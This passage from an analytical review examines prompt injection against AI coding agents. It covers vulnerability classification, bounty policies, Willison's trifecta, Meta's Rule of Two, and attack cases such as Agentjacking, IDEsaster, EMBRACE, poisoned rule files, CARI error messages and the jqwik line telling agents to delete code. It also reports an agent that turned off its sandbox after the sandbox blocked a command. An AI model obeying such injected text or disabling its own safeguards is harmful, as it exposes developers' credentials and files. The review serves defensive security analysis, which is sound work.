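- Langroid, a framework for building language-model applications, executed database commands that a model wrote and that prompt injection could influence. CIRCL's *Improper Control of Generation of Code ('Code Injection')* lists the flaw under code injection.
- The development tool Eclipse Theia automatically loaded prompt templates from a project, and these could replace the agent's system prompt. It resembles the Codex flaw, but GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists it as prompt injection.
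- Amazon's Strands Agents Tools had a flaw that let prompt injection get past the consent step for its shell tool, and GCVE lists that one under prompt injection too.
- vuln.today's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* includes a flaw in building-control software that let a privileged attacker substitute one file for another. The description mentions no language model, so the label is probably a mistake.

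Errors therefore run in both directions. The totals are also small and unstable. CIRCL's page had 29 records under CWE-1427 in mid-November 2026, while vuln.today's had 17 that month. These totals can't be meaningfully compared with the 8,984 records on CIRCL's page for code injection, a category that covers all kinds of software and has been in the catalogue far longer.

In April 2026 MITRE added *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, a guide to the weakness classes that matter for AI products. It lists 17, some specific to AI technology and others general software weaknesses that also appear in AI products. Prompt injection is in both groups. In the guide, excessive agency, which has its own entry on OWASP's list, is just another name for an old class, execution with unnecessary privileges.

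MITRE's CWE defines a weakness by the insecure behaviour, whether it comes from a design, a coding error, a configuration or a model's response to data. This is a reason for not making too much of the separation between instructions and data. MITRE also notes that many public reports about AI products come down to common software weaknesses. This expert support for the view that these are ordinary flaws deserves some weight, but CWE deliberately classifies behaviours without regard to their cause, so it can't be used to show that the cause is an old one. Shifat and colleagues' result is sound for implementation flaws, and they say that CWE leaves out the path through the model.

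The remedies in MITRE's entry also make prompt injection look easier to fix than it is for an agent. In one example, a program asks a model to explain the difference between two catalogue entries. The fix is to accept only "CWE-" followed by a number, which works because nothing else belongs in that field, but no such pattern exists for a bug report. In another example, the developer protects a secret by adding a system prompt instruction to refuse requests for it. MITRE describes the risk as "significantly mitigated", though it then recommends keeping secrets out of the prompt.

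The catalogue may improve. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) announced CWE version 5.0 on 28 October 2026, with 16 new weaknesses and a way to record that two classes overlap. But in CIRCL's copy after that release, CWE-1427 still has the same parent class and the same warning about indirect injection.

### What vendors accept as a vulnerability

A weakness won't get an advisory if the vendor decides it isn't a vulnerability. Anthropic's bug bounty policy of 7 May 2026 covers its infrastructure and code. It excludes "model content and responses", such as jailbreaks (attempts to make a model ignore its safety rules), harmful content and hallucinations. Prompt injection isn't among the policy's examples, so an injection that leads to stolen data could plausibly count as either a flaw in the product or a bad response from the model.

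TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers* reports that a researcher known as Wunderwuzzi showed that injected text could make Claude upload a user's private data to the attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic first classified this as a model safety issue, not a security vulnerability, but later acknowledged that reports of this kind were in scope.

In the mode that accepts edits automatically, Claude Code can change any file in the working folder, and other software may later execute one of those files. Under the policy, Anthropic doesn't consider this a vulnerability in Claude Code, because the user turned the mode on, so an injection that did its damage this way might never get a record. The policy probably also reduces the number of conventional records. Anthropic was preparing a general fix for commands that bypass Claude Code's permission prompt,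 and warned that it would probably close new reports as duplicates if that fix covered them.

OpenAI (2026) has separate bug bounty programmes for safety and security. The Safety Bug Bounty, opened in March 2026, covers problems that pose real risks even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. It explicitly includes third-party text that hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful, but excludes general jailbreaks. OpenAI's safety and security teams can pass reports between the programmes, so an injection report may be treated as a security matter, but it doesn't have to be one to be valid.

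A reported hijacking of an agent must also be reproducible at least half the time. The rule keeps reviewers from spending time on flukes, and it would hardly matter for a conventional bug, since most of those work every time under the right conditions. For prompt injection, the threshold is high. The programme would reject a report of an attack that worked in 20% of attempts, even though an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

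The format of advisories adds to the bias. An advisory names a package and a range of affected versions. This suits a faulty path check that version 0.2.111 fixed much better than it suits a model's tendency to follow instructions from untrusted sources. The same version of a harness can run several models, and a new model can change the agent's behaviour while the package stays the same.

No one knows how much prompt injection goes unrecorded as a result. Bounty rules at Anthropic and OpenAI don't govern projects such as vLLM or LangChain, so they can't explain most of what Shifat and colleagues found. The advisories are good evidence that conventional flaws are common and often severe in this software, and a developer would be wrong to ignore them to concentrate on prompt injection. But the figure of 18 in 100 is a proportion of published advisories, so it doesn't measure the share of successful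 attacks that depend on a model.

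## The view that known weaknesses become serious in combination

Security advisories usually name one package, so they are poorly suited to recording attacks in which no single package is at fault. Some researchers think many of the serious problems with coding agents are of this kind. In their view, an agent's parts are familiar and were reasonably safe when a person passed information between them. An agent passes text from one part to the next and acts on it before a person might notice something odd.

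*Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a demonstration built by Mozilla's Zero Day Investigative Network (0DIN). A repository contained normal-looking setup instructions and relied on a package that failed on first use, with an error message recommending another command. The harmful code arrived from the attacker's server only when that command ran, so nobody reviewing the repository would have found it. The agent followed the instructions, ran the recommended command, and gave the attacker a shell with the developer's privileges. A developer working by hand could make the same mistake, but installing a package, reading the error and trying again is the kind of work that people hand over to agents.

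If the parts are dangerous only together, removing one should stop an attack, even without fixing a bug or improving the model. This prediction follows less directly from the other two views.

### Three conditions for stealing data

The programmer who coined the term prompt injection, Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three things that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

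- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control;
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out.

An agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send data out can be made to steal that data by an instruction hidden in the content. The attack fails if the agent has no private data worth taking or reads no untrusted content that could carry the instruction. The ability to send data out is easy to overlook, because an agent with no email tool may still load an image from a web address or show the user a link to click, and either can pass stolen text to whoever runs the site.

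One tool server can meet all three conditions. GitHub's official server could read public bug reports, open private repositories and create pull requests (proposed changes that other people can see). A coding tool can also meet them by default. The security company PromptArmor showed that tiny text in a web guide could lead the model in Google's Antigravity to collect credentials and code from the user's project and send them out through its browser (Willison, 2025).

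Willison's record of past attacks gives the prediction some support. He lists 17 demonstrations of data theft, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to three reported shortly before he wrote in June 2025, and says that vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route the stolen data took. In those cases, attackers could presumably still fool the model, but they could no longer extract data by that route. The products may have had other routes, and the list is one careful observer's summary of cases he collected, not a controlled comparison.

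Developers who attach their own tools get less help from such fixes, because no vendor sees the whole combination. An agent with four tools that bring in outside text and three that can send data out has 12 possible routes for data theft (4 × 3). Adding a fifth tool that brings in text creates three more, even if that tool has no flaws of its own.

### The Rule of Two

Data theft is only one of the things an attacker might want. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the test by counting three properties:

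- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Meta's rule is that, until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these in a session. If a task needs all three, the rule requires that a person approve the agent's actions or that another reliable check validate them.

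"Changing state" includes editing a file, deleting a database or deploying software. Every agent that meets Willison's three conditions also has Meta's three properties, but the reverse isn't true. For example, an agent that reads a stranger's bug report and can wipe a production database has all of Meta's properties even if it can't send data to the attacker. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the change for this reason.

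The rule is stricter for coding agents than it looks, because an agent that edits files has property C from the start. Without supervision, it may read outsiders' text or have access to something sensitive, but not both. Meta's example is an internal coding agent that works on production systems and sees only data from approved authors. In the web shop, that filter would remove the customer's bug report and probably the rounding library's documentation. The agent would be safer but would lose much of the information it needed to fix the discount.

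Meta also allows an agent to change configuration partway through a session. For example, it can browse the internet first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. This works better for an agent that answers questions than for one that writes code. A coding agent still has the web pages in its context after the switch, so if it can edit sensitive files, it has all three properties.

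The table applies both tests to a coding agent that nobody supervises.

| Setup | Conditions for data theft | Rule of Two | What a hostile bug report could still cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's laptop, with credentials and network access | All three | Fails | Theft of the credentials |
| The same laptop without network access | No route out | Fails, since the agent can still change files | Damaged files, or a secret copied into a file that the developer later publishes |
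| Isolated copy of a public project, with network access but no credentials | No private data | Passes (A and C) | Damaged files in the copy, or a flaw hidden in the proposed change |
| Laptop with credentials and network access, but text from approved authors only | No untrusted content | Passes (B and C) | Nothing, if the filter keeps the report out |
| Private code that the agent can read but not change, without network access | No route out | Passes (A and B) | A misleading answer to the developer |

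Suppose the web shop's code is public and the agent works on an isolated copy with no passwords in it. This setup passes both tests, but a hostile report could still lead the agent to delete the project's software tests or loosen the login check. The developer can restore the deleted tests from the project's history in a minute. The altered login check is worse, because if the developer accepts the change without noticing the flaw, it reaches the live shop, which the agent never had permission to touch.

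Meta's diagram labels every pair of properties "Safe", according to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). In a correction to *New prompt injection papers*, Willison objected that untrusted input combined with the power to change state can do harm without any private data. He also recognized that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity. Meta claims less in the text of the rule than in the diagram. It says the rule is meant to prevent only the "highest impact consequences" of injection, and to supplement, not replace, least privilege (giving a program only the permissions its task requires).

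### IDEsaster: old editor features

The security researcher Ari Marzouk spent about six months in 2025 testing code editors with built-in agents. The Hacker News (2025) reported that he had disclosed more than 30 vulnerabilities, 24 of which had CVE identifiers, under the collective name IDEsaster. (An IDE, or integrated development environment, is a code editor with tools for building and debugging programs.) The affected products included Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, GitHub Copilot, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline. The attacks combined prompt injection with the products' legitimate features to steal data or achieve remote code execution.

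A legitimate editor feature can become dangerous when combined with an AI agent. Many editors let a settings file name a program that checks or formats the code. This carries little risk while only the developer edits the settings. An agent with permission to write files may be able to edit them too, and if it has just read a stranger's text, it may make an edit the stranger wants. The editor then launches the named program, as designed, and the attacker's code runs on the developer's machine.

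Marzouk told The Hacker News he was most surprised that several attack chains worked against every AI editor he tested. ReversingLabs quotes him as writing that the method affects nearly all coding assistants that use "the same base IDE". This shared base makes the result less surprising, because products built on one editor inherit its features and their failures are not independent. The number of affected products therefore reflects how widely companies reuse the editor more than how many of them made separate mistakes. Assigning 24 CVE identifiers can also make what is partly one shared problem look like a series of separate product bugs.

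### Agentjacking: false error reports

Sentry is a service that collects error reports from running software. A website that uses it includes a public key in its page code so that visitors' browsers can report crashes. Anyone can copy the key, but it only lets them send reports, not read them. As long as only people read the reports, a stranger who misused the key could do little more than clutter a developer's list with false errors.

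Developers then connected coding agents to Sentry through a tool server. *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (Tenet Security, 2026) showed that a stranger could use the same key to send a false error containing a section formatted like Sentry's own advice on resolving problems. When a developer asked the agent to deal with open errors, the tool server returned the false report with the real ones, and the agent ran the attacker's package with the developer's privileges. This gave the attacker access to cloud keys, GitHub tokens and the addresses of private repositories.

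Tenet found 2,388 exposed organisations and saw more than 100 agents act on false errors in controlled testing. It says it confirmed that agents ran the code at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. An attack on an exposed organisation succeeds only if someone there has connected an agent to Sentry and asks it to work on the errors, so 2,388 is not a count of compromised organisations. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* gives a success rate of 85% and names Claude Code, Cursor and Codex as the agents hijacked. A single rate for three products can hide large differences between them, like those between Claude Desktop and Cursor in tool-server attacks.

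Tenet overstates the difference when it writes that an agent, unlike a developer, cannot verify whether an error came from a real crash. A developer reading the same report sees the same text, and an agent could search the code for the function that supposedly failed. A developer may be more suspicious of an unfamiliar package, but that is a difference in habits, and Tenet didn't compare developers with agents. The Next Web reports that agents ran the code even when instructed to ignore untrusted data, which is better evidence that the model is part of the problem.

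Tenet's post supports more than one of the disputed views. It says the innovation is "not a novel exploit" but the ease and scale of the hijacking, which fits the view that known weaknesses become serious in combination. It also traces the flaw to a limitation of the models themselves, which is David C's position. Both can be true, because the models' weakness makes the combination dangerous and the connection to Sentry lets strangers exploit that weakness.

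Sentry learned of the attack on 3 June 2026. According to The Next Web, the company acknowledged the problem but called it "technically not defensible", and added a filter for one specific string instead of fixing the root cause. The filter will do little against an attacker who uses different words. Sentry's refusal to fix the root cause is easier to justify, because its customers need browsers they don't control to be able to report errors, and the same kind of text could reach an agent through support tickets or documentation. Infosecurity Magazine's *"Ghostjacking" Exploits AI Agents' Trusted Access* reports that Tenet later extended the idea to agents that use their existing access to reroute a company's email and web traffic.

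### EMBRACE: browsers inside coding tools

Ordinary browsers treat every page as potentially hostile. A page cannot run commands on the computer, a local file cannot read the user's other files, and only the browser controls what the address bar shows. Several coding tools now contain a browser so the agent can preview a project or read a tab's contents. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) reports that the company Forever Security tested five of these tools and found that each had weakened one of these protections. Its researcher Gal Weizman named the pattern EMBRACE, for an embedded browser that people trust like a real one. The article also includes the vendors' responses.

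| Product | What a page or local file could do | Position on 29 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Get the agent to run an attacker's command | Fixed on 1 October, three weeks after Forever's report, without a reply |
| GitHub Copilot | Display a false web address above a fake sign-in form | Fixed on 13 October, before Forever had filed a report |
| Claude Desktop | Read files elsewhere on the disk | Anthropic declined Forever's report of 23 July but accepted one that Noma Security filed a day later |
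| VS Code | Read files elsewhere on the disk | Microsoft declined the report; no fix |
| Codex | Read files elsewhere on the disk | OpenAI had not replied to a report of 27 July; no fix |

Cursor's flaw is the clearest case of an agent combining two weaknesses. The page showed the developer a harmless button and hid a command meant for the agent. The agent read the command and asked to run it, and the developer approved with one keypress. When the sandbox blocked the command, the agent turned the sandbox off and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so. The attack's success depends on the model, and it doesn't work every time.

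The model hardly matters in the three file-reading cases. The agent sets up a project and offers a link to what looks like an ordinary financial report. When the developer clicks it, a script in the page reads the developer's files. Claude Desktop and VS Code did restrict a local page to its project folder, but the restriction didn't cover background scripts that the page could start. Codex had no such restriction. A model that followed instructions perfectly and never confused them with data would have offered the same link. The agent contributed to the weakness because engineers had loosened a browser's rules so that the agent could use it.

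Noma's work on Claude Code's desktop app also supports this view. Cybernews' *Claude Code's preview pane could leak your secrets* describes a flaw called SneakPeek, apparently the one in the report that Anthropic accepted. A web page disguised as a test coverage report could read credentials as soon as Claude opened it in the preview pane, with no new permission prompt. Anthropic rated the flaw 8.7 out of 10. Its first patch closed the direct route to the files, but Noma found another through a background script, and Anthropic then released a fuller fix.

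"Combination" therefore covers two different faults. In the Sentry case, the model connects the parts while it works, so better-behaved models would help. In the embedded browsers, engineers mostly connected the parts in advance and can repair them as they would any browser bug.

### A new attack surface or an outdated threat model

Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, cited by ReversingLabs, says the IDEsaster research shows that the base editor has become part of the attack surface. 1Password, a password manager company, concludes instead that no single tool is flawed, but that adding agents to a familiar editor changes the threat model, meaning the attackers, inputs and harms the software should withstand. If 1Password is right, the companies that added agents should have rechecked who could now reach each existing feature.

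The formal definition of an attack surface helps to separate these claims. An editor's settings file was an untrusted data item before agents existed, because a downloaded project could contain one, and it can do the same damage now as it could then. But the attack takes less effort. An attacker who once had to get a developer to open a rigged project may now only need to file a bug report. A resource's ratio of damage to effort can therefore rise sharply even if the resource doesn't change. The connection to Sentry's tool server, by contrast, is a channel that the developer's machine didn't have before, so the attack surface has grown by this definition, even though every component is of a familiar type. Nobody dealt with the growth because the threat model was outdated, so the two descriptions are compatible.

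OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says that traditional security controls "must evolve" for agents. It argues that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions the agent may take there, so security teams have to check whom the agent is acting for. This advice extends an old principle, since Hardy described the same problem in a compiler in 1988, but agents need it applied more often.

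The choice of description matters most when someone has to take on a repair. Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever's reports because of Workspace Trust, a prompt that asks whether the developer trusts a project folder. Their position is consistent, since a trusted project's build scripts can already read the whole disk. Weizman replies that an agent is unusable in a folder the developer doesn't trust, so "everyone just hits 'Trust'". He has the better argument about the preview, because developers know that a build script runs code but reasonably expect a financial report opened in a browser to stay inside the browser.

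## Whether text in a repository can redirect an agent

A model may follow a malicious instruction in one run and ignore it in the next, unlike a faulty path check, which fails every time. Researchers therefore test whether attackers can exploit instruction-following by planting instructions where an attacker could, giving the agent an ordinary task, and recording how often it follows the planted instructions. Published rates range from below 1% to above 90%, and much of that spread comes from how researchers designed their tests.

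### Files an editor is meant to follow

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested Cursor and GitHub Copilot with 314 malicious requests in *Your AI, My Shell*. They took attack commands from Atomic Red Team, a public collection that companies use to check their security software, and described each one in neutral English, without words such as "steal". The requests covered 70 attack techniques, including listing a machine's settings, searching for passwords and creating user accounts.

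The researchers put each request into a coding rule file, an instruction file that developers often copy from public collections. They asked each editor to refactor a project according to the rules, and the editor could run commands without approval. A test counted as a success if the editor ran the target command, even if the command didn't finish its job. Each test ran only once.

Cursor's automatic mode, which chooses a model for the user, ran the unwanted command in 66.9% to 84.1% of tests, depending on the project. On one of the five projects, Liu and colleagues also compared editors and models, with 314 tests for each combination:

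| Editor | Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Chosen automatically | 83.4% |
| Cursor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% (73.9% elsewhere in the paper) |
| Cursor | Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| GitHub Copilot | Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
| GitHub Copilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

The same model could be much easier to redirect in one editor than in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to redirect than Claude 4 Sonnet in Cursor but harder in Copilot. Liu and colleagues chose these models in May 2025, and the percentages are a poor guide to current products.

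The wording of the request also mattered. In a smaller test with 20 payloads, 15 succeeded when the rule file gave the command priority over all other work and claimed it was for debugging. None succeeded with the debugging claim alone, and one succeeded with almost no framing. Even in 2025, putting a command in a rule file was rarely enough by itself. The near-zero results also make it unlikely that the lenient scoring counted commands the editor would have run anyway.

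Blocking the terminal would not have stopped the attack. In another 314 tests, the rule file included instructions for the agent to write the commands into a source file, and the commands appeared in 277 of the resulting projects (88.2%). They could then run whenever the developer started the program.

Rule files are an easy target, though, because an editor is supposed to follow them, unlike a customer's bug report. The experiment shows that poisoned rule files worked against two popular products in 2025, but it can't show how often an agent would obey text not presented as guidance.

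### Comments, configuration files and pull requests

A public competition tested text with less authority on a much larger scale. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran the competition with support from the UK's AI Security Institute and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, 8,648 of which succeeded.

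Fifteen of the 41 scenarios involved coding agents. The organisers copied real open-source repositories and took the opening conversations from real coding sessions. Participants could fill in one piece of text, such as a code comment, a configuration file or a pull request description. In one example, the user asks the agent to fix a bug, but the attacker wants it to insert a backdoor instead. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and didn't reveal this in its final message to the user.

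Pooled across all models, 2.51% of attempts succeeded in the coding scenarios, compared with 4.82% for agents that used other tools, such as email, and 3.13% for agents that operated a computer through its screen. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding conversations looked more like the models' safety training material because they were authentic. If so, the lower rate reflects that training rather than any inherent safety in coding.

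Participants had advantages that a real attacker would usually lack. They could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, and the organisers had switched off the vendors' additional filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn. That is reasonable given how much the participants knew, but the average also includes many failed attempts by inexperienced people, so a skilled attacker would do better than 2.51%.

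### Reusing an attack on another model

An attacker who plants text in a public repository usually doesn't know which model will read it. To measure how much this matters, Dziemian and colleagues reran up to 2,679 of the successful attacks, from all three kinds of scenario, against every model.

Attacks that worked on a weak model seldom worked on a strong one. None of the attacks that worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the competition. But the 44 attacks that worked on Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Even 44% is high, because attacks often failed when the researchers reran them on the same model they had originally worked on.

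The researchers think attacks strong enough to beat a well-trained model exploit weaknesses that models share. Another possible explanation is that the people who beat Opus 4.5 were the best attackers and wrote better text. Some separate evidence supports a shared weakness. One template, which told the model it was inside a simulation with a control panel, worked with minimal changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

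### Output from running software

In both studies, the hostile text was in place before the agent began the relevant step. *CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead examines text that a running program returns while the agent is using it. The name stands for Cross-Boundary Adversarial Runtime Injection, where the boundary is between people who control different parts of a project.

Suppose another team runs the payment service for the web shop. When the developer's agent calls the service and receives an error, that team may explain what went wrong in its service, but it has no right to change files on the developer's laptop. An attacker who controls the service can write an error message that presents such a change as the repair, and the agent may carry it out. Fu and colleagues call this "direct" injection because the service itself sends the text, though it is indirect by the usual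 definition.

Researchers built small to-do applications in four programming languages and asked five models to repair a failing test. They tested ten attacks, which ranged from revealing the machine's network address to sending an access key to the attacker, always with fake data. They ran each combination of language, model and attack 15 times, and the attacks succeeded in 2,845 of 3,000 trials (94.8%).

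That figure needs some discounting because the agent was Mini-SWE-Agent, which has almost no safety controls, and the models were small or older ones, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of the successful attacks were also fairly harmless. The network-address attack, for example, counted as a success as soon as the address appeared in the agent's output, and it worked every time.

A second experiment, by Fu and colleagues, is more informative because it changed only where the text appeared. They put the same words in three places and told the agent to look there, so the model read them every time. Each figure below covers 45 trials, 15 for each of three harmful actions.

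| Where the text appeared | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A debugging document written in advance | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| A log about the current failure | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| The service's reply to the agent's own request | 93.3% | 97.8% |

A model that ignores a suspicious paragraph in a document may therefore follow the same text in an error message. One reason could be that an agent must act on errors to finish its task. Another is that the researchers wrote the text as a diagnostic message, which looks natural in a service's reply but odd in a document. Text written to suit a document might have worked better there, so the experiment doesn't show that static files are safe.

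Commercial agents resisted the hostile messages more often. GPT-5.4-mini followed them in 84.7% of trials in Mini-SWE-Agent but 61.3% in Codex, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed them in 98.0% of trials in Mini-SWE-Agent but 58.7% in Claude Code. Neither product changed file permissions or added an attacker's login key when the message named the operation openly. When Fu and colleagues described the same operations in vaguer diagnostic language, between 33% and 47% of attempts succeeded. The products' resistance apparently depended more on certain words in the message than on whether a payment service had a legitimate reason to change a developer's files.

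Instructions to the model had a similar weakness. A general warning that test output might be unsafe left the attack success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94.7%. An explicit list of forbidden operations reduced it to 6.0%, but the agent then completed only 60.7% of comparable legitimate requests. Whether an agent should install a package or read a configuration file depends on who wants it done, and a list of forbidden operations doesn't account for that.

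One of the ten attacks wasted the victim's resources instead. The service kept returning failures with instructions to continue until the hundredth attempt. When the attack succeeded, the agent used between 2.7 million and 45 million tokens on a task that normally took fewer than 10,000. Fu and colleagues set no limit on the number of steps, and an ordinary limit would have ended the loop.

### The jqwik incident

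Snyk's *Protestware by open source maintainer to hinder agentic coding* (2026) reports that the maintainer of jqwik, a library that generates inputs for testing Java programs, added a line to its test output telling coding agents to disregard their instructions and delete all jqwik tests and code. He released the change in version 1.10.0 on 25 May 2026. Control characters erased the line on an ordinary terminal, so a developer running the tests by hand would probably not see it, but the line remained in the captured output that an agent reads.

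*Protestware for coding agents* (2026) reports that a user noticed the line two days later while looking at an automated dependency update. The maintainer, who considers generative AI unethical, had been open about his aim. The name of the function that printed the line described its purpose, and the release notes strongly discouraged using the library with coding agents.

Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, reportedly passed this test. *When the Maintainer Is the Attacker* cites a user who said that the agent noticed the line on its first test run, warned them and refused to delete anything. This is one person's report of one session. The instruction was also blunt, and it used a phrase that has appeared in prompt injections for years. If models have memorised what common attacks look like, as Ye and colleagues suggest, we would expect them to refuse here and to have more trouble with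 the plausible error messages in CARI.

Snyk points out that the incident involved no exploit and no stolen credentials. A developer who ran the library without an agent lost nothing. This makes it a clear real example of an attack that needs no bug, only an agent that might follow instructions in the text it reads. But the maintainer could have deleted files without an agent, because a test library already runs code with the developer's permissions. Writing the instruction in English let him target only people who work with agents. It also meant that the package contained no destructive code for a scanner to find, only a command to print some text.

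### Results in the 2026 system cards

Developers of leading models publish system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and safety tests. The cards cover newer models than the experiments do, but only some of their figures are specific to coding.

Anthropic's system cards have the clearest coding results. VentureBeat reports that in the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, all 200 attack attempts in a constrained coding environment failed. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that reviewed the June card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, gives an attack success rate of 0.41% on coding tasks, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. The attacker adapted to the model and had 200 attempts in each scenario. The 0.41% is presumably a share of attempts, since a share of scenarios that small would require at least 244 scenarios.

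Opus 4.8 has a higher rate than the older Opus 4.6, which could mean that the model got worse or that the attacker got better. Despite the fivefold drop, the June card's summary, in the copy published as *Claude Fable 5*, describes Mythos 5 as broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 in its vulnerability to malicious attacks on agents.

Gray Swan's benchmark, which mixes coding with other tasks, provides outside evidence. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results from the system card for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, reports that the model withstood 99.79% of indirect injection attacks in internal testing, up from 96.23%. The competition provides an outside comparison for Google's models.

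| Model | Test | Whose test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Coding, with 200 attempts per scenario | Anthropic | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Mixed tasks | Gray Swan | 0.2% on one attempt, 2.0% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Mixed tasks | Gray Swan | 20.0% within 15 attempts |
| GPT-6 Astra | Indirect injection | OpenAI | 0.21% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Reruns of competition attacks, mixed tasks | Gray Swan | 16% |

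OpenAI's figure deserves particular caution because the company trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and the internal test comes from the same programme. Astra may have done well partly because it had trained on similar attacks. The earlier figure of 96.23% apparently belongs to GPT-5.6 Sol. By that measure, fewer than 4% of attacks on Sol succeeded, while on Gray Swan's benchmark an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 20% of the time.

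### Why the rates cannot be compared

The two figures for Sol measure different things. Gray Swan's competition and benchmark produced at least six such figures for Claude Opus 4.5, which shows how far they can diverge. The benchmark figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the rest from Dziemian and colleagues.

| What the figure counts for Claude Opus 4.5 | Result |
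|---|---|
| Attempts in the competition that succeeded | 0.5% |
| Proven attacks on any model that worked on Opus 4.5 when rerun | 2.5% |
| Single "very strong" attacks in the benchmark that succeeded | 4.7% |
| Benchmark attacks that succeeded at least once in 10 attempts | 33.6% |
| Competition scenarios in which anyone succeeded | 35.1% (13 of 37) |
| Benchmark attacks that succeeded at least once in 100 attempts | 63% |

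The attack success rate per attempt depends on who is attacking. If a thousand beginners had joined the competition and all failed, the 0.5% rate would have fallen without the model becoming any safer. The rate per scenario depends on how long people keep trying, because a scenario counts as broken after one success, even among hundreds of failures. A best-of-many rate can't be interpreted without the number of attempts allowed.

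The success rate for a single attempt isn't enough to calculate the rate over many attempts, which also depends on how successes are distributed across scenarios. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once in 100 attempts more than 99% of the time. The benchmark found 63%, probably because some scenarios are much harder than others and repeating a hopeless attack doesn't help.

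An agent's resistance to attack also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that no attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded in the coding environment, but when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, single attempts succeeded 17.8% of the time and an attacker given 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. An agent whose coding tool includes a browser may work in both settings during one task, in which case the coding figure would cover only part of what it does.

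### What better models have changed

A fair comparison of older and newer models has to use the same attacks and count successes the same way. On Gray Swan's benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% of the time against Opus 5. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the competition's successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro had some advantage because it wasn't in the competition, so nobody had tailored attacks to it. But attacks tailored to Gemini 2.5 Pro made up at most a seventh of the collection, too few to explain the difference.

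The 84.1% from 2025 and the 0.41% from 2026 come from different tests, so the gap between them doesn't show that coding agents have become 200 times safer. Liu and colleagues used rule files that the editor was supposed to obey, and Anthropic did not. No one appears to have repeated the rule-file experiment with the newest models, or tried CARI's error messages on them.

More capable models are not necessarily more resistant to these attacks. On the same benchmark, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts in 20.0% of cases against GPT-5.6 Sol, barely below the 20.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Attacks were ten times as likely to succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Opus 5. In the competition, models that scored higher on a test of scientific knowledge were only slightly more resistant, and the correlation could easily be due to chance. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a developer's training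 methods matter more than a model's general ability.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. The headline overstates this, since some attacks on the same model still succeeded in Gray Swan's benchmark. But a single hostile comment now has a poor chance of redirecting an agent that uses one of the best models. More attempts or better text could help the attacker, whereas neither would get an SQL injection past a parameterised query.

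None of these attacks needed a coding error in the harness, which suggests that an agent's instruction-following is itself an entry point for attackers. How often attacks succeed depends largely on the model, which developers don't always choose. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, attacks succeeded most often in Cursor's automatic mode, where the product selects the model.

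## Whether tools, plugins and skills are an ordinary supply-chain problem

Installing a tool or skill gives its author more influence over the agent than a stranger gets by filing a bug report, because the agent treats installed components as its own equipment. Companies have long taken a similar risk with the software libraries they download. In a supply-chain attack, someone tampers with a component before it reaches the victim. The usual protections are checks on who published the component and whether it has changed since someone reviewed it. If these checks worked as well on agent components as on libraries, this would be an ordinary supply-chain problem.

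### Tools that influence the model before it calls them

A model can't request a tool unless its context describes that tool. When a session starts, the harness typically fetches a list of tools from each connected tool server. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary prose and a specification of the arguments. The list stays in the context throughout the session, so the model processes text written by each tool's author even if the developer's task never requires that tool.

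A malicious code library can sit on a disk for years, and it does harm only when an installation script runs or a program loads it.

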